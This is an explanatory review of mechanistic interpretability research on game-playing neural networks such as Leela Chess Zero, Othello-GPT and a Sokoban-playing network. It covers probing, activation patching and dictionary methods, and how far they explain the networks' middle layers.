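# How far mechanistic interpretability has explained the middle layers of game-playing neural networks

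## What the middle layers do, and what would count as explaining them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. They often study networks that play board games or solve puzzles. Such a network takes a position, or a list of the moves so far, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. The earliest layers encode the input, and the last ones produce the output, which for a policy network is a probability for each possible move. The layers in between are called the middle layers, and the numbers they compute for a given position are called activations.

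Anyone with the weights can print every activation, and anyone with a strong chess engine can grade the network's move, but neither explains why the network outputs that move rather than another. There is also no designer's plan that would explain it, because people design the training process and the training process sets the weights.

Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine, shows how wide the gap is. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version with 109 million parameters in 15 layers. Each layer has 24 attention heads, components that carry information from one square of the board to another. For every ordered pair of squares, each head computes an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much information flows. That makes 15 × 24 × 64 × 64 = 1,474,560 attention weights for one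 position.

The attention weights of all Leela's heads can be read, but few have a known meaning. Jenner and colleagues inspected example positions and found 78 heads out of 360 whose large weights follow the moves of a particular piece (22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks). A label like "knight head" describes the route information takes, but not what the information is. The weights are also hard to trace back to their causes, because Leela computes them partly with an extra sub-network, called smolgen, that takes in the whole board at once.

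The network's playing strength is much easier to measure than what its middle layers do. Jenner and colleagues put its rating on the chess site Lichess above 2600, with one pass through the layers per move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, ran the same network as a Lichess bot with some randomness in its opening moves and got ratings between 2099 and 2306, depending on the time control. Both results indicate a strong player, but a rating doesn't show how the network chooses its moves. In April 2026, Lin, Jin and colleagues, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, still described the understanding of Leela's internal computation as incomplete.

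### What training asks for and what it leaves open

The strong chess and Go networks in this field mostly follow an approach from DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, whose network is a function (**p**, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the position and θ stands for all the weights. The policy output, **p**, lists a probability for each move. The value head's output, v, is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

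Training starts from random weights, and the program plays against itself. Before each move it runs Monte Carlo tree search, an ordinary algorithm outside the network that explores future positions. Each search in AlphaZero's training ran 800 simulations. A simulation follows a line of possible moves from the current position, favouring moves that have few visits so far, that the policy rates highly and that have led to good values. The network then evaluates the position at the end of that line. The search's output, written **π**, is each move's share of the visits. If 600 of the 800 visits went to one move, 150 to another and 50 to a third, the shares would be 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. The program picks its move at random, with these shares as the probabilities, and plays on until the game ends with a result z.

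The weights then change so as to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The squared difference pulls the value head's forecast towards the actual result, the logarithmic term pulls the policy towards the visit counts, and the last term keeps the weights small. For chess, AlphaZero trained on 44 million games in about nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips.

The policy has to produce, in one pass, something close to what a search found with 800 simulations. The loss does not depend on how the network does this. A network could score well by storing a vast number of pattern rules ("a knight fork of king and queen is usually good"), by working through likely replies inside its layers, or by some mixture that matches no human description. Examining the middle layers is the only way to tell which. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied was trained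 slightly differently, on search results that an earlier model had generated, but they regard the objective as much the same.

When Leela competes as an engine, network and search work together, and the engine plays the move with the most visits. The search half needs no interpretability research, since programmers wrote it and it leaves behind a tree of positions with counts attached. Studies of the middle layers therefore switch it off, give the network one position and take the move probabilities as they come. Any look-ahead that remains has to happen within the layers. (Jenner and colleagues argue that in tactical positions some does.)

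### Four kinds of network

The Go networks are convolutional residual networks. AlphaZero's Go version receives the board as a stack of 17 grids of zeros and ones: the player's stones at the last eight time steps, the opponent's stones at the same steps, and one grid for colour. A convolution computes a new number at each point from a small neighbourhood of points, using the same weights everywhere on the board. "Residual" means that each block of layers adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it. Silver and colleagues noted that this design suits Go, whose rules are the same across the board and depend on which points are adjacent, better than chess, where a queen can cross the board in one move. With the usual 3 × 3 neighbourhood, information spreads one point per convolution, so a stone in one corner can affect the network's activations in the opposite corner only after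 many layers. Leela Zero, a Go program whose network is quite different from Leela's, stacks up to 40 residual blocks.

Leela is a transformer with one token for each of the board's 64 squares. Tokens are the items between which attention moves information; in a language model, a token is usually a piece of a word. Each square has its own list of 768 numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. At the end, the policy head scores a move by combining the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chessformer* that this layout lets each token specialise in its own square and lets researchers attribute activations to places on the board. They designed the architecture and have an interest in its merits, but they seem right about the second point. An experimenter can examine what the network holds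 at g6, and most of the chess experiments depend on this.

Other transformers never receive the board position. Othello-GPT, the subject of *Emergent World Representations* (2022), reads a list of earlier Othello moves and predicts which moves could legally follow. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) pairs it with a chess model of the same design, which learned from the text of 16 million Lichess games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Neither network was given the rules or trained to win. The Othello games consist of random legal moves, and the chess model imitates human players. Both networks have to compute the board position from the moves, whereas Leela receives it as input.

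The last design is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto target squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examines a recurrent convolutional network with only 1.29 million parameters. The network has three convolutional layers, runs through them three times for each step in the game, and carries its internal state over to the next step. Training rewarded it for placing boxes and finishing levels, penalized it slightly for each step, and used no tree search.

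### Ways of looking inside

A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(W**h** + b), where **h** is the list of activations, W and b are the parameters the probe learns, and g turns the result into a prediction. For example, a probe could predict from Othello-GPT's activations whether a particular square holds a disc belonging to the player to move. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's record and shortcomings in language research. One shortcoming is that a probe may learn to compute the fact itself instead of reading it from the network. Jenner and colleagues check for this by training the same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, since any accuracy it reaches there can't come from what Leela learned.

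Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from a different input and measures how the output changes. In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. To test whether the activation at h4 matters for that choice, the experimenter runs the network on a slightly altered board, copies the activation at h4 from that run into the run on the original board, and measures how far the probability of the knight move falls. The test can detect only information that differs between the two boards, because swapping identical information has no effect, however much the network depends on it.

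Researchers usually report such effects in log-odds. If a move has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). A fall of 1.88 in log-odds lowers a move's probability from 50% to about 13%, or from 90% to about 58%, so a change in log-odds has no fixed equivalent in percentage points.

Ablation is a blunter method that removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. It can still be very fine-grained. In the knight puzzle, an experimenter can zero the single attention weight through which g6 receives information from h4 in one head and leave the other 1.47 million or so unchanged. Such zeros may never have occurred in training, so a drop in performance can reflect general disruption. A good ablation study therefore compares the effect with that of removing a similar component elsewhere.

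The logit lens applies the network's own output head to a middle layer to see which move it would produce there. Leela rescales its residual stream after every layer, which breaks the simplest version of this method. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set what all later layers would add to zero but keep the rescaling. For one checkmate puzzle, the lens gives queen moves at the input, captures in the early layers, checks by layer 9, and the correct knight sacrifice only in the final output. The lens may miss information that later layers still need to process.

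All four methods need someone to decide beforehand what to look for or where, whereas sparse dictionaries start from the activations themselves. They rely on the idea that a list of 768 numbers can carry far more than 768 features if only a few are active at a time. A dictionary learns a large set of units and describes each activation with a handful of them. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation it receives, while a transcoder predicts a layer's output from the layer's input **x**. The transcoder computes **z** = TopK(W_E **x** + b_E), which sets all but the K largest entries to zero, and outputs W_D **z** + b_D as its prediction. Lin and colleagues found a transcoder unit in Leela's first layer that marks the opponent's knights with 100% precision and 100% recall, so in their sample it was active on every such knight and nowhere else. This is an easy case because the network's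 input already contains the location of every knight.

### Four standards of explanation

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as having knowledge that can be used to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Most findings about game-playing networks fall short of this demanding definition in different ways, so it helps to grade them by four increasingly strict standards.

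1. *Decoded.* A simple model can read the information from the activations.
2. *Used.* Changing the information inside the network changes the output in the way that the information implies.
3. *Computed.* Researchers can give the steps by which the network's weights produce the information and turn it into a preference for a move.
4. *Predictive.* The account forecasts what the network will do in new positions, mistakes included.

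A probe alone can show only that a property can be "decoded" from a network's activations, not that the network uses it. For example, a probe might read "the king is in danger" from Leela's activations because they contain the enemy queen's location. Leela could use that location to choose its move without relying on anything resembling danger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions a simpler possibility, that the probe is reading information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports an experiment with artificial data in which probes of a language network recovered a property well above chance, even though the property was random noise with respect to the task. Networks with less capacity carried less of this irrelevant information, so the problem may be worse in large networks.

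In the Sokoban network, too, a probe could decode information fairly well even though editing the activations along its direction rarely changed behaviour as expected. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes for several facts about the network's future behaviour. They then shifted the activations along the direction each probe reads, by the smallest amount that raised the probe's score to a chosen level, and checked whether the network's later actions changed to match. A probe for which box comes next had an F1 score of 74.2 (F1 combines precision and recall, with 100 as the maximum), but the edits worked in only 5.5% of cases. A probe for the direction in which boxes will move had a modestly higher F1 score of 86.4, but its edits worked in 49.3% of cases, about nine times as often.

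The 5.5% figure is weaker evidence than it may seem that the network ignores the next box. Each edit changed only one square, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that contradictory information on other squares sometimes disrupted the network's behavior. Edits that are too strong also make the network act at random. An intervention can therefore fail because the network doesn't use the information or because the edit was poorly made, so a failure is less conclusive than a success with decent controls.

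Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the general point using a ladder from the statistician Judea Pearl, whose three rungs are associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. "Decoded" corresponds to the first rung and "used" to the second. On this view, a successful intervention supports a claim about its effect under the conditions tested, but does not establish that the edited component is *the* mechanism or that the effect carries over to other inputs.

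Much of the best-known work on games shows that a network uses an internal representation but doesn't explain how the network computes it. A clear example is *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), which reports control over Othello-GPT's predictions through simple vector arithmetic on its internal board. Jenner and colleagues have interventions in Leela with large effects, but say they lack a precise description of the algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues see the same pattern across the field, with much more study of activations than of how the weights compute them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) is an exception. It analyses the convolutional weights that the Sokoban network uses to build its plan, and claims to have reverse-engineered a substantial part of the mechanism.

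Correctly predicting a network's moves is evidence of an explanation only when the predictions follow from an account of the steps the network takes. A second neural network that closely imitated Leela would predict its moves in new positions without explaining how Leela chooses them. Sharkey and colleagues describe tests that do rely on such an account. One uses the account to anticipate unusual failures. Another replaces part of the network with a handwritten version and checks whether the whole network still behaves as before, as an earlier team did with the curve detectors of an image-recognition network.

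### Why games are a good place to try

Training a probe requires labelled examples. In most domains people have to supply the labels, which costs money, and they sometimes disagree. In chess, a short program can list every square a knight attacks in any position, without error. Researchers can also check a dictionary unit against an exact written rule, as Lin and colleagues did, instead of relying on a person's impression of what the unit responds to. For networks that read move lists, researchers always have the true board for comparison, and there are far too many possible Othello games for a network to have memorised them.

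Researchers can use strong chess engines to judge which moves are best. Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a record of the best play for both sides, so they knew which future moves to look for inside Leela. They also had a fair idea of what an algorithm for choosing moves might look like, because people have written chess programs by hand for decades. Few other tasks that networks perform at a high level have known solutions of this kind.

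These advantages have limits. Jenner and colleagues point out that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly, so it is risky to generalise from Leela to networks that do other things. The exact labels also cover only what the rules define. A program can count a Go group's liberties, the empty points next to its stones, but a strong player cares more about how many moves the opponent would need to capture the group, and the two numbers often differ. If a network computes something closer to the player's number, a probe for the liberty count will score a little below perfect, and researchers will not be able to tell why from its accuracy alone.

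## How networks trained only on move lists represent the board

Othello-GPT has to compute the board from a list of moves such as C5, C4, D3. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues gave it the design of a small language model, with 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer, and a residual stream of 512 numbers for each move. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the central four, which are occupied from the start. The token vectors begin as random numbers, so at first they contain no information about which squares are neighbours, such as B4 and C4. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and a second version learned from championship games, of which there were about 140,000.

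On games outside the training set, the main version's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02%.

### Why the last move on a square does not settle its colour

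In Othello, a player places a disc so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The discs in between flip to the player's colour, and a move that flips nothing is illegal. With letters for rows and numbers for columns, Black starts on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4. A game could go as follows.

| Move | Player and square | Discs that flip | Colour of C5 afterwards |
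|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black C5 | D5 | black |
| 2 | White C4 | D4 | black |
| 3 | Black D3 | D4 | black |
| 4 | White C6 | C5, D5 | white |
| 5 | Black B5 | C4, C5, D5 | black |

C5 appears only once in the move list, but the disc there flips twice. Black placed it, yet it is white after move 4. To know the disc's colour, one has to follow what later moves did along every line through C5.

### The first probes and edits

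Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were right at most 79.6% of the time, not much better than the 73.3% they reached on an untrained copy of the network. Probes with one hidden layer, which compute softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂**h**)) from the activation **h**, reached 98.3% at layer 7 but never passed 74.6% on the untrained copy. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form.

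The comparison with an untrained copy does not rule out that training gives the network only the information needed to work out a piece's colour, and that the probe's hidden layer combines that information into the colour. This turned out to be roughly correct.

To find out whether the network uses the information, Li and colleagues picked one square and changed the activations until the probe gave it a different colour. They moved the activation step by step in the direction that most reduced the probe's error with respect to the board they wanted:

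**h**′ = **h** − α ∂L(p(**h**), B′) / ∂**h**

Here p(**h**) is the probe's prediction, B′ is the desired board, L is the cross-entropy between the two, and α sets the size of the step. They applied the edit at the last move in the list, in five successive layers. Editing one layer was not enough. When they changed the colour of C4, for example, the next layer restored the original, and the change held only after further edits in later layers.

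If the network uses the edited board, its predictions should match the moves that are legal on B′. When N moves are legal there, the test counts the illegal moves among the network's N most probable moves and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions after editing averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. Since each wrong move adds one error of each kind, at least 94% of the cases had no errors. The 2.68 figure also means that changing one disc usually altered only one or two legal moves, so the network's other predictions had to stay the same.

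A harder set of 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach. These cases averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. This result is the more convincing of the two because training can't have included any such board, so stored associations between familiar positions and moves would not be expected to help.

Li and colleagues also used the edits to map which squares a prediction depends on. For each square, they changed the network's representation of that square and recorded how far the probability of the chosen move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also contributed, as one might expect if it imitates players who are trying to win.

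### Mine, yours and empty

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move, rather than by disc colour. In the game above, White moves next after B5, so the black disc on C5 counts as "yours".

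The relation between the two sets of labels explains why linear probes failed earlier. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. Its color is therefore an exclusive-or of its "mine" or "yours" label and whose turn it is, which a probe with a hidden layer can compute but a linear probe cannot. The nonlinear probes were probably computing this exclusive-or themselves.

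Relative labels suit the network's task because they make the rule for legal moves the same for both players. An empty square is legal if an unbroken line of "yours" discs leads from it to a "mine" disc. Oddly, a disc that isn't flipped switches label every turn, because the player to move changes, while a disc that is flipped stays "yours".

For each square s, the linear probe computes

**p**ₛ = softmax(Wₛ**h**)

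where softmax turns three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Wₛ has three rows of 512 numbers, one row for each label. On games held back for testing, accuracy rose from 90.9% at the earliest point that Nanda and colleagues probed to 99.6% near the top of the network. With black and white labels, linear probes never got past 75.0%.

Each row of Wₛ is also a direction in the network's activation space, which makes editing very simple. If **w**ₛ,꜀ is the row for square s and label c, the edit is

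**h**′ = **h** + α**w**ₛ,꜀

An experimenter can turn an opponent's disc on C5 into the player's own by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction for C5 at each layer. Edits like this left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 for no edit. Erasing a disc by pushing along the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method. One addition per layer therefore controls the network at least as well as an optimisation that can change the activations in any direction, which is decent evidence that the probe's directions are close to the ones the later layers respond to.

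As with the earlier method, the edits worked only when Nanda and colleagues applied them to enough layers. They suggest this may be because later layers still use information that earlier layers wrote before the edit, or because the network partly undoes the change.

The network also represents which discs flip on the current move. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect these discs, and its F1 score reached 97.1. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of them shifted the network's predictions towards the board on which that disc had not flipped. This edit reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, though it worked less well than the other edits. The researchers had not expected the network to represent flips, because its 8 layers are too few to update the board move by move through a 60-move game.

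Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, reported the same relative encoding a month later. They found that a linear probe succeeds even on an Othello-GPT with a single layer. This is somewhat surprising, because one layer has very little capacity to simulate a game flip by flip. Either there are shortcuts for working out flips, or much of the board can be read without tracking flips.

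### How much of the board can be guessed without flips

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured that share. His method places a probe's accuracy between two reference points. The floor is the accuracy that a separate model reaches from a chosen set of simple facts about the input, without any access to the network. The ceiling is what the full input allows, which for Othello is 100% because the moves determine the board. The probe's score is then the share of the gap that it closes:

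U = (A_probe − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor)

Garg built three baselines from progressively richer facts, none of which involves working out which discs have flipped. The richest records whether a square has been played, by which player and how many moves ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if discs never flipped.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy, black/white/empty | Accuracy, mine/yours/empty |
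|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 62% | 62% |
| Also: recent moves and distance to the last move | 66% | 66% |
| Also: who played on the square, and when | 80% | 81% |
| Linear probe on Othello-GPT | 74% | 99% |
| Nonlinear probe on Othello-GPT | 89% | 98% |

The main claim of Nanda and colleagues holds up well against baselines that predict the board from simple facts. These baselines are often right, mostly because empty squares are easy to predict. On occupied squares alone, the baseline that uses the most facts gets only 65% of the relative labels right. Across all squares, it leaves about 19 percentage points to gain, and the linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" gains about 92% of them.

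Linear probes that predict black and white from the network's activations reach about 75% accuracy, below the 77% reached from the placement facts alone. Garg also gave a linear probe the placement facts and the activations together. Its accuracy stayed at 77% with black and white labels, but with relative labels it rose from 81%, the score from the placement facts alone, to 99%. The 75% score is therefore no evidence that the network computes flips, even though it is higher than the score on an untrained copy.

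The nonlinear colour probe closes only 45% of its gap in Garg's test, but he trained it on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than the original study used. The original accuracy of 98.3% would close about 91% of the same gap, if results from different test games are comparable. The 45% is therefore weak evidence against the earlier result.

Garg himself raises a more serious reservation, that the floor depends on which facts one allows. A model that guessed flips by rules of thumb would raise the floor and shrink the 92%. His result shows that the activations contain the effects of flips, but not whether the network follows the flips exactly or approximates them with many local rules.

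The relative labels depend on whose turn it is. A player with no legal move must pass, but the move list doesn't record passes, so counting moves gives the wrong player afterwards. In Garg's test games, Othello-GPT still predicted a legal move in 98.67% of positions after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall. This suggests it does more than count moves, though many passes come late in the game, when there are few empty squares to choose from.

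### One structure behind 64 probes

A set of linear probes describes the board with 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions. This description does not show that "mine" on C5 and "mine" on C6 refer to the same state on neighbouring squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) tested whether the directions can be built from shared parts.

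Their probe learns one vector **r**ₛ for each square and one vector **f**꜀ for each label, which serves all 64 squares. It also learns a linear map that turns the activation **h** into a matrix B. The score for label c on square s is

score(s, c) = **r**ₛᵀ B **f**꜀

To check for "mine" on C5, the probe multiplies B by the vector for C5 on one side and the vector for "mine" on the other. With 52 numbers per square and 2 per label, it reaches 99% accuracy using 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Of the two numbers for each label, one separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates the two players' discs.

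The saving is smaller than it looks. Adding the same amount to all three scores does not change the softmax output, so three labels need only two independent comparisons, and 128 directions are enough for the whole board. The shared probe extracts 52 × 2 = 104 numbers from the activation, about a fifth fewer than 128. Lee and colleagues compared it with an ordinary compression of the linear probes, which had the same number of parameters but reached only 85% accuracy. That compression extracts only 80 numbers from the activation, however, which may account for part of the difference.

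The geometry of the square vectors is better evidence. Lee and colleagues found that roughly 60% of the squares' nearest neighbours among these vectors were true neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns separating two squares accounted for 54% of the variation in similarity between their vectors. The figure was 24% when they trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, made by adding up a random vector for each square and its label, and it fell to 3% when the boards' labels were chosen at random. These comparisons matter because Li and colleagues had already seen a rough board-shaped grid in their probes' weights, and a jumbled version of it appeared even for the untrained network.

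Edits through the shared probe also work. The experimenter swaps one label vector for another within B and translates the change back into the activation. Average errors were close to zero, even when several squares were edited at once. However, Lee and colleagues tried a range of edit strengths on every test position, which makes low error counts easier to reach than with a single fixed strength.

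The 64 probes share a structure in that a common set of square and label vectors reproduces them almost completely. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself stores squares and labels separately or multiplies them together. They also had to specify in advance that their probe would use squares and labels.

### Seven language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the question to seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After each model was trained on the full set of random games, its top move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary language hurt performance more often than it helped. After 2 million games, GPT-2's error rate was 10.4% when it started from scratch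 and 14.1% when it started from its language-trained weights.

Yuan and Søgaard then compared the models' internal representations. They learned a linear map from one model's activations to another's on the same games. After mapping, the cosine similarities between the two sets ranged from 69% to 97%. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as considerably stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes provided.

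That conclusion is hard to accept. The comparison relates the models only to each other, not to the true state of any square. It uses the final layer, where two models could look alike simply because they predict similar moves. It also uses models trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, these models still chose illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time, so they did not share an accurate grasp of the rules.

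In a further test, the vector closest to a predicted square's vector often belonged to an adjacent square. This fits the geometry that Lee and colleagues measured, but the evidence comes from a few example positions. The study does establish that learning to make legal Othello moves from move lists doesn't depend on one particular architecture.

### Chess from move text

Chess notation usually gives the piece and the square it moves to, as in "Nf3" for a knight, but not the square it came from, so a network has to infer which square is now empty. Chess pieces never change colour as Othello discs do, so a floor of the kind Garg calculated would probably be higher for occupied squares in chess than in Othello.

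Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained linear probes on networks that had learned to predict the text of human games. He probed for the board and also for the players' strength, which helps predict their next moves. His data include every player's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. He first trained a probe to estimate White's rating from the network's activations between turns 25 and 35. Even a probe trained on a network with random weights was off by only 215 points on average, because most ratings are fairly close together. He therefore used probes to classify whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050 instead.

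The probe for skill was most accurate at the final layer, while the probe for the board was most accurate earlier. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board and a range of plausible moves while estimating the players' skill in parallel. This is a reasonable guess, but a probe's accuracy at each layer shows only where information is easiest to read. The skill result goes beyond what Othello-GPT's random games could show, because random moves carry no information about a player's skill.

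In both chess and Othello, different orders of moves can lead to the same board. If a network represented only the board, its activations would be the same for each of those orders. A probe that works across many games shows only that the same directions work for many orders. History does seem to matter in Othello-GPT. When Li and colleagues sorted their results by how long each square had been in its current state, moderately sized nonlinear probes did worst on squares that had changed very recently or a long time ago. The network seems to take a while to fully register a recent flip.

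### Decoded and used, but not the whole account

Othello-GPT's board representation meets the first two of the four standards. The linear probe decodes the board far more accurately than placement alone allows, and the edits show that the network uses it, even on impossible boards. The shared vectors for squares and labels describe the same board more compactly. For chess, Karvonen's probes show that board state and skill can be decoded. Yuan and Søgaard's similarity scores don't show even that, because they don't give the state of any square.

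None of these experiments shows the steps that lead from a move list to the flipped discs, so they don't meet the third standard. Some evidence also suggests that the network doesn't always use the board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where the probes got all 64 squares right with the first layer where the logit lens gave the correct legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the full board, and this happened more often as the game went on. The effect remained when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make the moves legal.

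Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move whatever surrounds it, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict legal moves. The probes' accuracy also drops in this phase, perhaps because predicting moves no longer requires the exact board or because the network cannot keep track of it. The board representation still affects the predictions, since editing it after move 30 left only 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edits.

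When researchers edit the board that Othello-GPT represents internally, the edited board predicts well which moves the network will then treat as legal. The represented board is much less useful for explaining the network's mistakes. Someone who knew only that the network contains an accurate board and uses it would predict a legal move every time, and could not tell which positions produce the rare illegal ones.

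## How Othello-GPT computes the board and finds legal moves

Researchers usually describe Othello-GPT as first updating its internal board and then working out the legal moves from that board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) number the eight layers from 0 to 7 and place the board in layers 0–4 and the legal moves in layers 5 and 6. They think layer 7 mostly cleans up the output.

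In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier moves, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) with 2,048 neurons processes the result for each move separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and, when active, adds a fixed vector back to it. Researchers can compare a neuron's weights with the directions that linear probes use to read the board to see which squares affect the neuron and which squares it changes.

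### From the move list to the board

The best-understood part is how the network finds empty squares. A square never becomes empty again once it holds a disc, so checking whether the square appears in the move list is enough. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* attributes this check to the token vectors, which mark the square of the latest move, and to some attention heads in layer 0, which copy that mark to later moves. A calculation from the weights in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* confirms this. Nanda and colleagues compared what the layer 0 heads write for each move with the probe's "empty" direction for that square, and found an average cosine similarity of −0.86, close to the −1 of exact opposites. A probe for empty squares was right 76.8% of the time before these heads and 98.9% immediately after them.

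Disc colours are harder to compute because later moves can flip discs. A transformer can't do exactly what a person would, which is to take the board after the previous move, add the new disc and flip the discs it captures. When layer 3 processes move 20, it can use what layers 0–2 computed for move 19, but the finished board for move 19 only emerges in later layers. The network therefore has to build each board from unfinished earlier boards.

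*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, the write-up of a bachelor's thesis, reports that most attention heads attend either to the current player's earlier moves or to the opponent's, with weights that hardly vary between games and usually shrink for older moves. It proposes that the heads copy each disc's colour from those moves, with extra weight on moves that flipped the disc. In one example, the network had the wrong colour for a disc at move 18, and the heads corrected it at move 19, apparently because the disc had flipped at move 16.

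To test the idea, the thesis author predicted the colours that the attention layers would write, using little more than the "mine", "yours" and "flipped" directions. Across 64,000 games, the predictions matched the layers' actual output on 81.8% of occupied squares. The author calls the circuit a rough approximation, which seems fair.

In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) traced individual computations in a smaller Othello network with 6 layers and 1.2 million parameters. They trained a sparse dictionary on the output of each attention layer and each MLP, then used the weights to calculate how much each earlier dictionary unit contributed to a later one. One unit in layer 2 represents the state of several neighbouring squares. One attention head copied a disc's label to this unit unchanged from two moves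 earlier, when the same player was about to move. Another head used the label from the previous move, when the labels had the opposite meaning, and changed "mine" to "yours".

He and colleagues also found how the network detected one flip, after White had just captured a single black disc on a diagonal. The attention heads in layer 0 supplied the positions and colours of the three discs in the line. The MLP in layer 1 combined them like an AND gate, with one unit marking the middle disc as flipped. This explains the flip step by step, but the case is easy because the players had placed all three discs on the last three moves, so the network needed almost none of the earlier game.

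The method also has weaknesses. It treats part of each MLP as fixed to divide up the contributions. For 180 units, He and colleagues compared the method's five largest contributors with the five that ablation identified. The overlap averaged 0.68, where 1 would mean identical sets. In the layer 2 example, the three largest contributors made up only a small part of the unit's activation, although most of the others had similar meanings. He and colleagues present these circuits as case studies and don't claim they are general.

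Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe's F1 score for detecting flipped discs rises from 75 at the earliest point they tested to 95 by layer 3. This fits the idea that early layers update the board, but doesn't show whether they use one procedure for all squares.

### The case for a bag of heuristics

A rival account holds that Othello-GPT has learned "a bag of heuristics" rather than any such procedure. The heuristics are many rules, each about a few particular squares. Each rule is right most of the time, and together they almost always give the right answer.

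*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* follows one such rule in detail. Roughly, if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, neuron 421 in layer 1 shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". A4 lies on the edge of the board, and the other three squares run inwards from it. A player who moves to A4 often captures discs along that line, which then belong to the next player's opponent.

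The rule is sometimes wrong, because a disc on A4 can capture in another direction instead. In 13 of 50 games, B4 and C4 were not both "yours" after the move on A4. In six of these, one of the two squares was empty and the neuron stayed inactive. In the other seven, at least one of the discs was "mine", but the neuron fired anyway and pushed the internal board toward the wrong state. Later layers corrected the error by layer 4 at the latest.

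The case study also traces how the neuron stays inactive when B4 is empty. Three attention heads in layer 0 carry a signal from the move on B4, if there was one. Without that signal, neuron 377 in layer 0 fires and suppresses neuron 421. (The study did not trace the corresponding check for C4.)

In the game where the investigation began, neuron 421 supplied about 37% of the shift in C4 between layers 0 and 1, and the move to A4 accounted for about 60% of the neuron's activation. The rule therefore explains some 20–25% of the shift. Two other neurons, which also push discs in that column towards "yours", supplied another 30%. The case study's conjecture is that very many rules of this kind produce the whole board.

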